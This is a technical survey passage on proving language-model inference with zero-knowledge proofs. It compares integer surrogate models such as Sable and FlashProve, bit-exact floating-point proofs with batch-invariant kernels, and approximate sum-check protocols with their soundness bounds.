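To sample a token, the model gives each token an integer weight out of 4,096, computed from the exponential of its score. Three tokens whose scores are 0, 1 and 2 below the highest, at temperature 1, get weights of 4,096, 1,507 and 554, for a total of 6,157. The seed supplies a 30-bit random number for each position in the text. If this number is 70% of its maximum, the model multiplies 6,157 by 0.7 and rounds down to 4,309. The first token covers 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 5,602, so the model picks the second. If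 a token is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top token, its weight rounds to zero, so the model can never pick it.

All these tables have to be identical on every machine. Solberg rounds each entry of the exponential tables to the nearest integer, and uses 60-digit arithmetic to recalculate any entry that is close to halfway between two integers.

### One valid answer per step

Range checks rule out false integers, but a step could still allow several plausible results, and the prover could then choose whichever suited it.

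For example, to fit the row (300, −40, 7) into integers from −127 to 127, the model has to divide by a power of two, called the row's scale, and round. Dividing by 4 gives (75, −10, 2). Dividing by 32 gives (9, −1, 0), which also fits but loses most of the detail. F_O requires the smallest divisor that works. The prover shows that 4 is the smallest by pointing to an entry that would not fit with the next smaller divisor, in this case 300, because 300/2 = 150 is more than 127.

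Ties also need a rule, so if the model always picks the highest-scoring token and two tokens tie, F_O takes the one with the smaller number. Mixture-of-experts models need the same rule, because each layer contains many alternative blocks (experts) and sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. Sable covers one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token. The proof shows that the chosen eight have the highest scores and that any tie went to the expert with the smaller number.

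Solberg proves two theorems about the complete set of equations:

- **No overflow.** As long as the range checks and other lookups hold, each equation is true modulo p exactly when it is true over the integers.
- **Determinism.** For given inputs and weights, each step has exactly one valid output, the one that F_O defines.

Together, these theorems imply that any intermediate values satisfying every equation and lookup must be those from the actual run of F_O. The theorems involve no probability, so integer rounding adds nothing to the soundness error.

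They assume that the committed weights lie between −127 and 127, which Sable's proofs do not check. If the model is open, anyone can verify this by recomputing the commitment. If the weights are secret, the commitment comes from the provider, whom the customer doesn't trust and who could commit to weights outside this range to cause an overflow. Solberg suggests a one-time proof that checks the range of each weight, but has not built it.

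### Where the random checks enter

Once the computation is a set of exact equations, the verifier must check that they hold everywhere, without reading the tables. It checks matrix products with sum-check and lookups with LogUp, both at random points, as described earlier. Equations that must hold in every row of a table need one more technique, called a zerocheck.

An equation's error is the difference between its two sides. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover uses sum-check to show that the multilinear extension of the list of errors is zero there. Checking only the sum of the errors would not be enough, because an error of 1 in one row and −1 in another would cancel. If even one row is wrong, the extension is a nonzero polynomial, so by the Schwartz-Zippel lemma it is unlikely to be zero at a random point. In Sable, which uses at most 48 variables for this check, the random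 point misses a wrong row with probability at most 49/p⁴, or about 2⁻¹¹⁸.

The largest error in Sable comes from testing the commitment at 153 random positions. If a committed table is not close to a valid encoding, each test misses this with probability up to about 0.717. All 153 tests miss it with probability up to about 0.717¹⁵³, which is the 2⁻⁷³·⁴ given earlier, or 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ counting the proof-of-work puzzle.

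Solberg uses the largest error term as the total instead of adding the terms up, because the security of an offline proof depends on the round-by-round error. By the earlier rule for offline cheating, a prover that computes 2⁶⁴ hashes succeeds with probability at most about 1 in 700 billion.

### FlashProve

FlashProve applies the same idea to a larger model and keeps the weights secret. Anthropic developed it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems. Its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve starts from a third-party release of the model with 4-bit weights and turns it into an integer function with tables for the non-linear steps. A proof therefore covers this compressed version, not the weights Meta published.

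FlashProve works in the 64-bit "Goldilocks" field, the integers modulo 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1, which has far more room than Sable's field but takes twice as much memory per element. A matrix product entry of size 2²⁹ could grow by a factor of more than 30 billion before wrapping around, and 130,050 × 2¹⁴ fits easily. The proof still needs bounds to rule out overflow, but they are much easier to satisfy.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes the design as an interactive oracle proof turned into a cryptographic proof with hash functions. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover's messages can be long tables, but the verifier reads them at only a few random positions. The prover uses a hash tree to fix each table before the verifier picks the positions. Like Sable's weight commitment, FlashProve encodes its tables as a polynomial's values at many points (Reed-Solomon codes). Anthropic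 expects the design to resist quantum computers because it relies on hash functions rather than problems such as discrete logarithms.

The weights stay secret because both the commitment and the tests on the tables are zero knowledge. This protection covers at most 688,127 batches per commitment. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, consistent with Razzaq's figure of about 16 million.

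The FlashProve team also proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in the proof assistant Lean. Pogorelec describes two verifier programs, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean as a reference. The team proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The C++ verifier has no such proof, but it gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test.

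This rules out many mistakes in the mathematics, but Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. A person still has to check that the Lean statements mean what they should. The prover program is not formally verified. This does not affect soundness, which holds for any prover, even a malicious one, but a bug in the prover could make an honest proof fail or leak information about the weights.

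### Earlier systems and DeepProve

These designs build on several years of work. SafetyNets avoided non-linear functions that are hard to prove, but later systems were designed to prove more of the networks people used. According to Solberg, zkCNN (2021) introduced a sum-check argument for convolutions, the main operation in image-recognition networks, using ideas from GKR. zkLLM (2024) applied sum-check to language models of up to 13 billion parameters, with a lookup argument for non-arithmetic steps and a special protocol for attention. Other systems, such as ZKML and ezkl, translate a model into a circuit for a general-purpose proof system.

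Solberg criticizes zkLLM and zkGPT, its successor for smaller models, for approximating the non-linear functions without specifying exactly which integer function the server has to run. That matters because the first position depends on proving the same function that produced the customer's answer.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses the integer approach with a general-purpose proof system called Kimchi. The paper represents all of a model's parameters as integers, including the constants in softmax and in the step that encodes word order.

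DeepProve proves inference for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 from the prompt to the end of the answer, although the two models use different forms of attention and normalization. Gailly and colleagues call it the first efficient system for proving complete language-model inference. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM as focused on components such as softmax. Solberg, however, credits zkLLM with proving whole models.

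The main difficulty for DeepProve is that a language model generates text one token at a time. A circuit that included this loop directly would either grow with the square of the text's length or have to simulate computer memory, which takes a lot of computation. Gailly and colleagues instead have the prover generate the answer outside the proof and then prove that the finished sequence is correct. Solberg does the same in Sable, with a single pass over the whole text.

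### The model providers actually run

The main objection to all these systems is that providers do not run integer models. Song calls the integer version a "surrogate". As described earlier, an honest provider that answers in floating point may be unable to produce a valid proof.

Solberg agrees that answers from other software will generally fail, but concludes that the provider should serve the integer model. The customer's answer and the proof then come from the same function, so rounding can no longer cause a mismatch between them.

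This reply removes the mismatch, but completeness is still not perfect. F_O is undefined on inputs that push certain intermediate values out of range, and an honest prover has to stop on such inputs. Solberg sets the scales with a safety margin to make this less likely. If the weights are public, the customer can run F_O to check whether the provider had to stop.

Providers would have to agree to serve an integer model. Solberg has built a serving engine for F_O, and methods that compress language models to 8-bit integers already exist, but F_O also replaces every floating-point non-linear step with a table. A provider would need new software for attention, normalization and sampling, and would have to test the model's quality again, because the integer version is slightly less accurate.

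Song designed FlashProve-Next to avoid these changes by leaving the production system alone. But the integer approach has the advantage that the difference from the original model is fixed. Anyone with the integer model can measure its accuracy once and publish the result, and each later proof applies to that same model. If the provider keeps serving in floating point, the difference can vary with the batch size and the software.

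By default, FlashProve checks that a token is the integer model's top choice. According to Solberg, it also has an optional policy that checks a stored reply against a looser standard, which can accept tokens that were close to the integer model's top choice but didn't match it. Under this policy, the integer computation behind the scores is still exact, but the proof doesn't show that the integer model would have written the same reply.

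## Second position: prove the floating-point operations bit by bit

The second position keeps the floating-point model that the provider developed and tested, instead of replacing it with an integer model, and includes the rounding in the proof. This is possible because, for a given rounding mode, the floating-point standard, IEEE 754, allows exactly one result for each addition, multiplication, division and square root. The result's sign, exponent and significand are integers, so a prover can commit to them and show in a finite field that they follow the standard. The proof then covers the arithmetic that the provider advertises, and the verifier doesn't need to allow for rounding differences.

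### One addition

Suppose the prover claims that 250 + 22.625 = 272 in bfloat16. With significands of eight binary digits, the inputs are 250 × 2⁰ and 181 × 2⁻³. The exact sum is 272.625, and bfloat16 has only even integers at that size, so 272 is correct. The proof has five steps:

1. **Order the inputs.** The exponents differ by 0 − (−3) = 3. A range check shows that this is not negative, so 250 has the larger exponent.
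2. **Align them.** In units of 1/8, the first number is 250 × 2³ = 2,000. The factor 2³ comes from a table of powers of two.
3. **Add.** 2,000 + 181 = 2,181.
4. **Normalize.** The result can keep only eight binary digits, so the prover drops the last four. Two comparisons show that four is the right number, because 2,181 is at least 128 × 16 = 2,048 and less than 256 × 16 = 4,096.
5. **Round.** The prover writes 2,181 = 16 × 136 + 5. It shows that the remainder is between 0 and 15, and that it is less than 8, so the result rounds down to 136. The answer is 136 × 2 = 272.

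Only the third step is an ordinary field addition. The others take one table lookup and five comparisons or range checks. This is an easy case. If the remainder were exactly 8, there would be a tie, which the standard rounds to the even significand, so the proof would also need the last digit of 136. Subtraction can cancel the leading digits and shift the result the other way. If the exponents are far apart, the aligned number would overflow the field, so the proof has to cap the shift.

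Comparisons take a lot of work to prove because a finite field has no order. *Spain*, a paper on proofs for numerical computations by DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, describes the usual method. To show that a k-bit difference is not negative, the prover supplies its k binary digits. One equation per digit, b(1 − b) = 0, shows that the digit is 0 or 1, and one more shows that the digits represent the difference. A 24-bit comparison takes 25 of these equations, which are called constraints. The number of constraints largely determines the prover's work.

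*Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (2023), whose proofs about crowdsourced answers needed decimal arithmetic, reports 131 gates for a 32-bit addition and 82 for a multiplication. Multiplication takes fewer gates because the exponents are added and nothing needs aligning. Circuits that work on single bits are much larger. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites 2,456 gates for a 32-bit addition and 8,854 for a multiplication in such circuits.

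### The rounding rules of real chips

GPUs do not always follow the standard. According to Cankaya, the matrix unit of Nvidia's A100 adds eight products to a running total in one step. It lines up all nine numbers in a window of 26 binary digits, drops any digits outside it, adds the rest and cuts the result down to the 32-bit format.

This can change the answer. For example, when eight products that each equal 1 are added one at a time to a running total of 16,777,216 under the standard's rules, each addition rounds back to 16,777,216. On the A100, the window is just wide enough to keep the 1s, so the result is 16,777,224. An honest provider using A100s would therefore fail a proof based on the standard's rules.

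The chips' own rules are still deterministic, and Cankaya has described them in enough detail to reproduce them. A CPU-only emulator predicts the exact bits that several Nvidia GPUs produce, including for a full pass through the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. It needs a separate profile for each chip generation and a 4 GB table of outputs from the unit that computes exponentials. A proof system would need the same information as constraints and lookups.

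### Proving a small relative error

A cheaper variant gives up the exact rounding rule. Apart from overflow and extremely small numbers, correct rounding changes a result by at most a fixed fraction of its size, which is 1/256 in bfloat16. The prover can show just that. If t is the exact result of an operation and c is the claimed one, the condition is

|c − t| ≤ δ·|t|.

Garg, Jain and colleagues developed this approach in *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations* (2022) to avoid translating the standard into binary circuits. That translation makes the prover's work grow polynomially with the number of digits.

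The drawback is that several results can pass. If the exact sum is 500.625, correct rounding to bfloat16 gives 500, but 502 also passes because its relative error is below 1/256. A dishonest prover can choose between them, and over a long sum it can make every error go in the same direction. For 5,120 positive numbers in the 32-bit format, this could shift the total by about 0.03%, roughly 70 times as much as an honest prover's rounding errors, which partly cancel. That shift is less than the error that a single rounding to bfloat16 can introduce, but it could change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

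### ZIP

Riasi and colleagues use relative errors to prove non-linear functions in double precision. Their system, ZIP, handles functions such as GeLU, an activation function similar in shape to Qwen's. They estimate that writing out one GeLU as individual double-precision operations would take about 6.8 million constraints. ZIP replaces this with a comparison:

1. The server computes the function in ordinary double precision and passes the result, y, to the next layer.
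2. The prover selects a polynomial that approximates the function near this input. A public table of 70 entries holds the coefficients of eight such polynomials.
3. The prover shows that all the coefficients belong to the same polynomial, in the right order, and that the input lies in the interval which that polynomial covers. An ordinary lookup argument would let it mix coefficients from different polynomials.
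4. The prover evaluates the polynomial, f, in floating-point arithmetic and shows that |y − f| ≤ δ·|f|.

This takes 5,830 constraints, about 1,170 times fewer. The approximation is used only for checking, so it does not reduce the accuracy of an honest run.

However, the tolerance is wide. In the experiments, δ is 0.09 for GeLU, 0.009 for exponentials and 0.0009 for two other activation functions, whereas double precision has a rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶. In the non-linear steps, the proof therefore guarantees only one to three of the roughly 16 digits that an honest computation gets right. A dishonest server could move every GeLU output up or down by 9% of the polynomial's value and still pass. Riasi and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious prover can deviate within the bound.

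The tests of ZIP used two small models and a 48-core CPU server. With GeLU, LeNet-5, which recognizes handwritten digits and has about 60,000 parameters, took 21 minutes to prove and 6 minutes to verify. This version also allows a small tolerance in the matrix products. Without that tolerance, proving took 40 minutes. A small version of the language model BERT, with 11 million parameters, took 37 hours to prove and 51 minutes to verify. Its linear layers, for which ZIP borrows an earlier method, took 34.5 of the 37 hours, so the non-linear functions are no longer the bottleneck for this model.

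### Fixing the order of additions

A bit-exact proof also has to specify the order of the additions, which ordinary servers change with the batch size. The provider can use batch-invariant kernels instead of recording the conditions of each run. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of its position in the batch and which other requests share the batch.

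Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* introduced a widely used set of these kernels in 2025, which always split long sums the same way. LMSYS built them into SGLang, a popular serving system. In one test with 50 trials, the ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave one.

The deterministic kernels are slower, and using them can slow other customers' requests too. In an experiment in *LLM-42*, adding one request that needed deterministic output to ten ordinary ones forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

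Two systems from November 2026 avoid most of this slowdown by keeping the fast kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch so that the order of additions doesn't change. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, so only the serving software's choice of kernels and settings has to be fixed. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, this choice depends on a program with 8,076 intermediate values, but fixing three of them makes the choice independent of the batch.

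| Method | Measured by | Time relative to ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS | 1.34 on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues | 1.59 to 6.34 |
| Batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another serving system | *BlockLock* | more than 2 |
| Batch-invariant mode of vLLM | Xin and colleagues | 2.83 to 10.3 |
| Fixed batch shape | *BlockLock* | 1.05 to 1.07 |
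| Fixed choice of kernels | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 |

The figures for the same mode differ partly because LMSYS tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, while Xin and colleagues tested models of 30 and 70 billion parameters on four GPUs under varying load.

AI developers also have a reason to want a fixed order. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then trains on them, and the training software recomputes the probability of each token. With ordinary serving, Xin and colleagues found that only 1% to 48% of the recomputed probabilities matched the originals bit for bit. One bfloat16 training run collapsed with ordinary serving but stayed stable with Detent. DeepSeek has also adopted batch-invariant kernels and, according to Cankaya, claims minimal overhead in its V4 technical report.

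These methods fix the order only for a particular type of GPU, software version and division of work between GPUs. A provider that upgrades its software may therefore have to publish a new specification.

### A virtual machine with built-in bfloat16

A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs an ordinary program and proves that it followed every instruction, so developers don't have to design a new proof system for each model. Existing machines are poorly suited to floating point because they need about 1,000 instructions to emulate a single multiply-and-add. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes adding a dedicated circuit for this operation. The proposal is about training, but inference uses the same arithmetic.

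The circuit multiplies two bfloat16 numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit running total. The product of two 8-bit significands has at most 16 bits, so it normally fits in the 32-bit format exactly, and only the addition rounds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 30 to 50 constraints for the multiplication and 40 to 60 for the addition, or about 90 in total. Activation functions would use a table of all 2¹⁶ possible bfloat16 inputs, at about 15 constraints per lookup. Other circuits would compute exponentials, logarithms, division and square roots, at 200 to 250 constraints each.

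Even so, proving every operation is impractical. One training step of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, which 1,024 GPUs would take more than 170 years to prove at the speed the proposal assumes. Instead, the developer would commit to the results of each matrix product, and an auditor would pick 4,605 random entries for the virtual machine to check. This would reduce the proving time for one step to about seven hours.

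If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, an auditor who checks entries one by one misses all the wrong ones with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. But a typical product in this model has 33.6 million entries, and if just one is wrong, the auditor finds it only about once in 7,300 attempts. Freivalds' check in a large finite field would almost certainly detect the same error.

Most of this system does not exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of making training deterministic at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. The proving speed and the figure of 90 constraints are estimates, and the number of constraints could be anywhere from 50 to 150. They write that nobody has proved a full training step in native floating point, even for a transformer with a million parameters, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.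 Their circuit assumes the standard's rounding rules, so each type of GPU would need its own version.

### The number of constraints

Sum-check can prove an integer matrix product without separate constraints for each multiplication. Rounding breaks the algebra this relies on, so a bit-exact floating-point proof has to cover every multiplication and addition individually.

In Qwen2.5-32B, passing one token through a single 5,120 × 27,648 weight matrix takes about 142 million multiply-and-adds. At 90 constraints each, that is 12.7 billion constraints, 24 times what DeStefano and colleagues give as the practical limit for a prover on one machine (about 2²⁹, or 540 million). The model has several such matrices in each of its 64 layers. Non-linear steps are also slow to prove. ZIP takes 240 milliseconds to prove one GeLU, compared with less than half a millisecond in two fixed-point systems.

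Riasi and colleagues reply that ZIP is an unoptimized prototype. They expect a 100-fold speedup from splitting the work across many machines and up to 600-fold from specialized chips, which they say could cut proving time to seconds. If both gains multiplied in full, the 37 hours for the small BERT model would shrink to about 2 seconds, but Qwen2.5-32B has about 3,000 times as many parameters.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to reduce the number of constraints per multiply-and-add to between 30 and 50, which would make proofs at most three times faster. They note that training in 8-bit integers would remove the problem, because Freivalds' check would then work directly, but no leading developer trains a model entirely that way. They think an algebraic test that tolerates rounding could bring a larger gain, of one to two orders of magnitude, and suggest the approximate sum-check of Bitan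 and colleagues as a starting point. Such a test would need commitments that remain sound for approximate values, and a tolerance tight enough that cheating can't pass as rounding error.

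## Third position: let the proof itself tolerate small errors

A bit-exact proof is slow because it has to reproduce every rounding. The third position drops that requirement. The prover and the verifier both calculate with rounded numbers, and the verifier accepts a check if its two sides are close. Bitan and colleagues presented a sum-check protocol of this kind at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026. It proves claims of the form

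H ≈ Σ g(b₁, b₂, …, bᵥ),

where the sum again runs over all 0/1 values of the variables.

The verifier limits only the distance between H and the exact real-valued sum, so an honest provider may add the terms in any order, on any chip and in any batch, as long as the result is accurate enough. In the relative-error proofs of the previous section, a dishonest prover could push every rounding in the same direction. Here, doing so cannot push the total error past the verifier's limit.

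### Two thresholds

The protocol has a tolerance δ, which is the mismatch the verifier accepts, and a claim error Δ, which is the size of error it is meant to catch. An honest prover, whose H is within about δ of the true sum, always passes. A claim that is off by more than Δ fails with high probability. The protocol guarantees nothing for errors between these two limits. Some gap is unavoidable, because a verifier with a sharp cutoff at Δ would have to distinguish claims that are arbitrarily close together.

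The messages are the same as in exact sum-check, but the checks change:

1. In the first round, the verifier checks that H and p₁(0) + p₁(1) differ by at most δ.
2. In round k, it checks that the previous message's value at the last challenge and pₖ(0) + pₖ(1) differ by at most δ/2ᵏ⁻¹.
3. At the end, it checks that pᵥ(rᵥ) and g(r₁, …, rᵥ) differ by at most δ/2ᵛ.

The tolerance halves in each round because a dishonest prover can halve its error in each round without any luck. If a sum of two values is off by 1, each value may be off by only 1/2. An honest prover can meet the tighter checks because it adds half as many numbers as in the round before and so accumulates less rounding error.

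Rounding also sets a lower limit on δ. If each operation has an error of at most ε, an honest prover is sure to pass when δ is at least about d·2ᵛ·ε. With 30 variables and degree 2, that minimum is about two billion times ε.

### Bounding small values instead of counting roots

Exact sum-check works because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. The approximate protocol needs a limit on how often a polynomial that is large somewhere can be small. For one variable, Remez's inequality provides this limit, and the earlier 4δ^(1/d) was a simplified form of the inequality. The sharp form uses the Chebyshev polynomials, which start with T₁(x) = x and T₂(x) = 2x² − 1. The one of degree d grows roughly like xᵈ.

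Let M be the largest absolute value of a polynomial on an interval, and let λ be the fraction of the interval on which its absolute value is at most s. Then

M ≤ T_d(2/λ − 1) · s.

If M is much larger than s, the right-hand side can only keep up when λ is small. Sergey Tikhonov and Peter Yuditskii proved the corresponding inequality for the unit circle, the complex numbers with absolute value 1, in 2020. If μ is the fraction of the circle on which the polynomial is at most s, then

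M ≤ T_d(1/sin(πμ/2)) · s.

For example, if a degree-2 polynomial reaches a million times s somewhere on the circle, solving 2x² − 1 = 1,000,000 gives x ≈ 707. Then sin(πμ/2) is at most 1/707, so μ is at most 0.09%. The table shows the limits on μ for other degrees at the same ratio.

| Degree | Largest fraction of an interval | Largest fraction of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002% | 0.00006% |
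| 2 | 0.28% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 10% | 3.4% |

For low degrees, the circle is better by a factor of about π, so it is the better place to draw challenges from.

A verifier draws its challenges from a finite set, so Bitan and colleagues use n equally spaced points. On the circle these are the nth roots of unity, the complex numbers whose nth power is 1. The region where the polynomial is small consists of at most d arcs, and each arc can contain one more point than its length suggests. This gives their approximate version of the one-variable Schwartz-Zippel lemma:

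Pr[ |p(r)| ≤ s ] ≤ d/n + (the limit from Remez's inequality).

For s = 0, the second term disappears and the classical bound d/n is left.

Das and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound for the circle with an argument closer to root counting. The absolute value of a polynomial at r is, up to a constant, the product of the distances from r to its roots. If the polynomial at r is smaller than α times its maximum, then r must be unusually close to at least one root, within an arc that covers at most a fraction α^(1/d) of the circle. There are at most d such arcs, so the probability is at most

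d · (α^(1/d) + 1/n).

With d = 2, α = 10⁻⁶ and many points, this gives 0.2%, compared with 0.09% from the sharp inequality.

### How a lie shrinks

The tolerance still lets a liar make gradual progress, even with challenges from the unit circle.

Suppose the current claim is off by e. The liar's next message must differ from the correct one by a polynomial s(x) with s(0) + s(1) = e, to within the tolerance. After the challenge r, the claim is off by |s(r)|, so the liar wants an s that is small at as many challenges as possible.

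The earlier lie, s(x) = e·x, no longer works, because every challenge on the unit circle has absolute value 1 and the error stays at e. A better choice is

s(x) = e(1 + x)/3,

which satisfies the condition because e/3 + 2e/3 = e. The new error is 0.67e for the challenge 1, 0.47e for i and 0 for −1. The geometric mean of |1 + x| over the whole circle is 1, so over many rounds the error typically falls to a third each time. The tolerance only halves. Relative to the tolerance, the error falls by a factor of 1.5 per round, or about 190,000 over 30 rounds.

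If messages can have degree 2, as in a matrix product, the liar can use e(1 + x)²/5 instead. The error then typically shrinks relative to the tolerance by a factor of 2.5 per round, or almost a trillion over 30 rounds. A lie that starts a few hundred billion times larger than δ passes about half the time, and the liar doesn't need an especially lucky challenge in any round.

The standard soundness proof, which bounds the chance of bad luck in each round and adds the chances up, copes badly with this. It has to pick a factor by which the error is unlikely to shrink in any one round, and then assume that the error shrinks by that factor in every round. Bitan and colleagues instead follow the whole distribution of shrinkage through all the rounds. A dishonest prover succeeds only if v independent random factors multiply to less than (v + 1)δ/Δ, apart from the classical kind of luck. Their bound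 on the soundness error is

vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c),

where S is the set of challenges and c depends on the degree. It is about 3d if the challenges come from a real interval and about 2d if they come from the unit circle. For d = 2, the values are 5.86 and 3.97.

The first term is the exact protocol's error. The second term falls slowly as Δ grows, and on the circle with degree 2, Δ must be about 16 times larger to halve it.

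### An inner product of length 2³⁰

Bitan and colleagues give a numerical example in which two hospitals each hold a list of 2³⁰ (about a billion) values. The hospitals are honest, but the owner of the data may not be. The owner wants to convince a verifier that the lists are nearly uncorrelated, meaning that their inner product is close to zero. To compute the inner product themselves, the hospitals would have to exchange about as much data as a whole list. With sum-check, each hospital only has to compute a weighted sum of its own data, which gives the value of its list's multilinear extension at the final random point.

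Here v = 30 and d = 2. With 240 challenge points, the first term of the bound is 60/240 = 1/4. For a total error of 1/2, the second term must also be 1/4, so

2³⁰ · (31δ/Δ)^(1/3.97) = 1/4.

Solving this gives a Δ about 2¹³² times larger than δ. The formula simplifies a sharper bound, which Bitan and colleagues optimize numerically to reduce the ratio to 2¹¹¹.

| Analysis | Error | Δ/δ |
|---|---|---|
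| Each round separately, real interval | 1/2 | 2⁴⁴⁴ |
| Closed formula, real interval | 1/2 | 2¹⁹² |
| Closed formula, unit circle | 1/2 | 2¹³² |
| Numerical optimization, unit circle | 1/2 | 2¹¹¹ |
| Numerical optimization, unit circle | 2⁻³⁰ | 2²²⁷ |

An error of 2⁻³⁰ also requires more than 64 billion challenge points, since 240 points leave the first term at 1/4. The larger set adds little overhead because the verifier can send a challenge as a 37-bit index.

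Double precision has 53 significant bits, which is far too few. Suppose every value in the lists is at most 1 and each operation has an error of about 2⁻⁵³. To accept honest provers, δ has to be about 2³¹ times that error, or 2⁻²². For a soundness error of 1/2, Δ is then 2⁸⁹. The inner product cannot exceed 2³⁰, so the bound would not rule out any claim.

To have a 50% chance of catching an error of size 1, the parties need about 142 bits after the binary point. For an error of 2⁻³⁰, they need about 258. The prover can get this precision on floating-point hardware by representing each number as a sum of several doubles, but each operation then takes many ordinary floating-point operations.

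A single entry of a matrix product in a language model is a much shorter inner product. For an inner dimension of 8,192, the closed formula requires a ratio of about 2⁶³ for an error of 1/2, and δ has to be about 2¹⁴ times the rounding error. Together these require 77 bits, still more than double precision has and about ten times as many as bfloat16 has.

### Security without interaction

Gradual shrinking is most harmful under the Fiat-Shamir transform, because a dishonest prover can retry offline until it gets a moderately favorable random challenge in each round, instead of needing a very favorable one in a single round.

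The 227-bit version of the inner product has the same soundness error of 2⁻³⁰ in a live exchange. Over 30 rounds, the liar has to shrink the numerical error by a factor of 2²²⁷ relative to the tolerance, or about 190 per round. With a well-chosen polynomial of degree 2, about one challenge in 20 does this, so the liar needs around 20 attempts per round, or 600 hashes in total. Exact sum-check with the same soundness error would take about a billion hashes.

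Bitan and colleagues bound the round-by-round error on the unit circle by

d/|S| + 2 · (δ/Δ)^(1/(vd)),

and they describe an attack that comes within a small constant factor of it, so a better proof cannot remove the problem. In nearly all earlier protocols with v rounds and a live error of ε, the round-by-round error is either about ε or about ε^(1/v). Here it is about ε^(2/v), which they call intermediate security.

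To bring the round-by-round error down to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, close to what Sable achieves, the inner product would need a ratio Δ/δ of about 2⁶⁰⁶⁰. Running many copies of the protocol in parallel might take less computation. If Bitan and colleagues' conjecture about how much this helps is right, about 1,080 copies of the 227-bit version would be enough. Until someone proves the conjecture or accepts the extra precision, the protocol mainly suits live checks.

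### Other ways to prove sums of real numbers

Bitan and colleagues compare the precision their method needs with two alternatives that keep every check exact. One runs ordinary sum-check on real numbers without rounding, so the challenge in each round adds digits to the numbers. The other turns the statement into one about integers or fractions and reduces it modulo a large random prime. A nonzero integer has only a limited number of prime factors, so a false equation remains false modulo almost every such prime. The rest of the proof can therefore take place in a finite field.

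In the table, the target soundness error is 2⁻ᵏ. The last column uses v = 30, d = 2 and k = 40, a common choice for live protocols. All figures omit constant factors.

| Method | Bits of precision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real arithmetic | vdk + log(vd) | about 2,400 |
| Reduction modulo a random prime | log(vd) + ak | about 6 + 40a |
| Approximate sum-check | the larger of log(vd) + k and v + vd + dk | about 170 |

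The factor a is greater than 1 and depends on the computation, such as how many multiplications follow one another. If a is 2 or 3, the random prime needs fewer bits than the approximate protocol. Bitan and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no general advantage in precision. They expect it to be faster because the prover performs fewer operations at high precision and can use floating-point instructions, but they have not measured this.

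Chen and colleagues had earlier found a way to include rounding in an exact proof. They replace the finite field with the integers modulo pᵉ, which can be written as e-digit numbers in base p. Rounding down then means removing the last digit, which a polynomial of degree less than ep can do. GKR can check this polynomial like any other part of the circuit. A smaller base reduces the computation the polynomial needs but weakens soundness, so they draw the challenges from a larger number system that contains the original one.

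For a chain of twelve 128 × 128 matrix products with 16-bit fixed-point rounding, their prover took 3 minutes per product, compared with 2.5 hours for the original GKR protocol. This proof is for one particular rounded result, as with the integer models, whereas the approximate protocol accepts any result that is close enough.

### From one sum to a whole circuit

A neural network needs many sums, each depending on earlier ones, and Bitan and colleagues leave the extension to such computations open. The usual proof for a circuit compares polynomials in many variables at a random point. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma has no useful approximate version for such polynomials, as the product x₁x₂⋯x₃₀ showed.

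In November 2026, Das and colleagues avoided the need for such a lemma. Their version of GKR starts from a single output number, so there is no table of outputs to compare at a random point. Each later challenge tests a polynomial in one variable, and the bound for the unit circle applies at every step. The difficulty is keeping every point on the circle.

They first change how the gates are numbered. Ordinary GKR labels the gates in a layer with zeros and ones. Das and colleagues use roots of unity, in the simplest case 1 and −1. If a layer has two gates with the values 5 and 6, its extension is

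5(1 + z)/2 + 6(1 − z)/2 = 5.5 − 0.5z,

which gives 5 at z = 1 and 6 at z = −1. All labels and challenges now lie on the unit circle.

Ordinary GKR merges two claims about the same layer by picking a random point on the line through the two original points, which would take the protocol off the circle again. For example, the point halfway between 1 and −1 is 0. Das and colleagues keep both original points. The prover sends the claimed values a and b, the verifier draws a random root of unity λ, and the next sum-check starts from the single number a + λb.

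If the two values have errors e₁ and e₂, the combined error is e₁ + λe₂. The prover fixed both errors before it learned λ, so they rarely cancel. The bound for degree 1 implies that the combined error has at most about a 1% chance of being less than 1% of the larger of e₁ and e₂.

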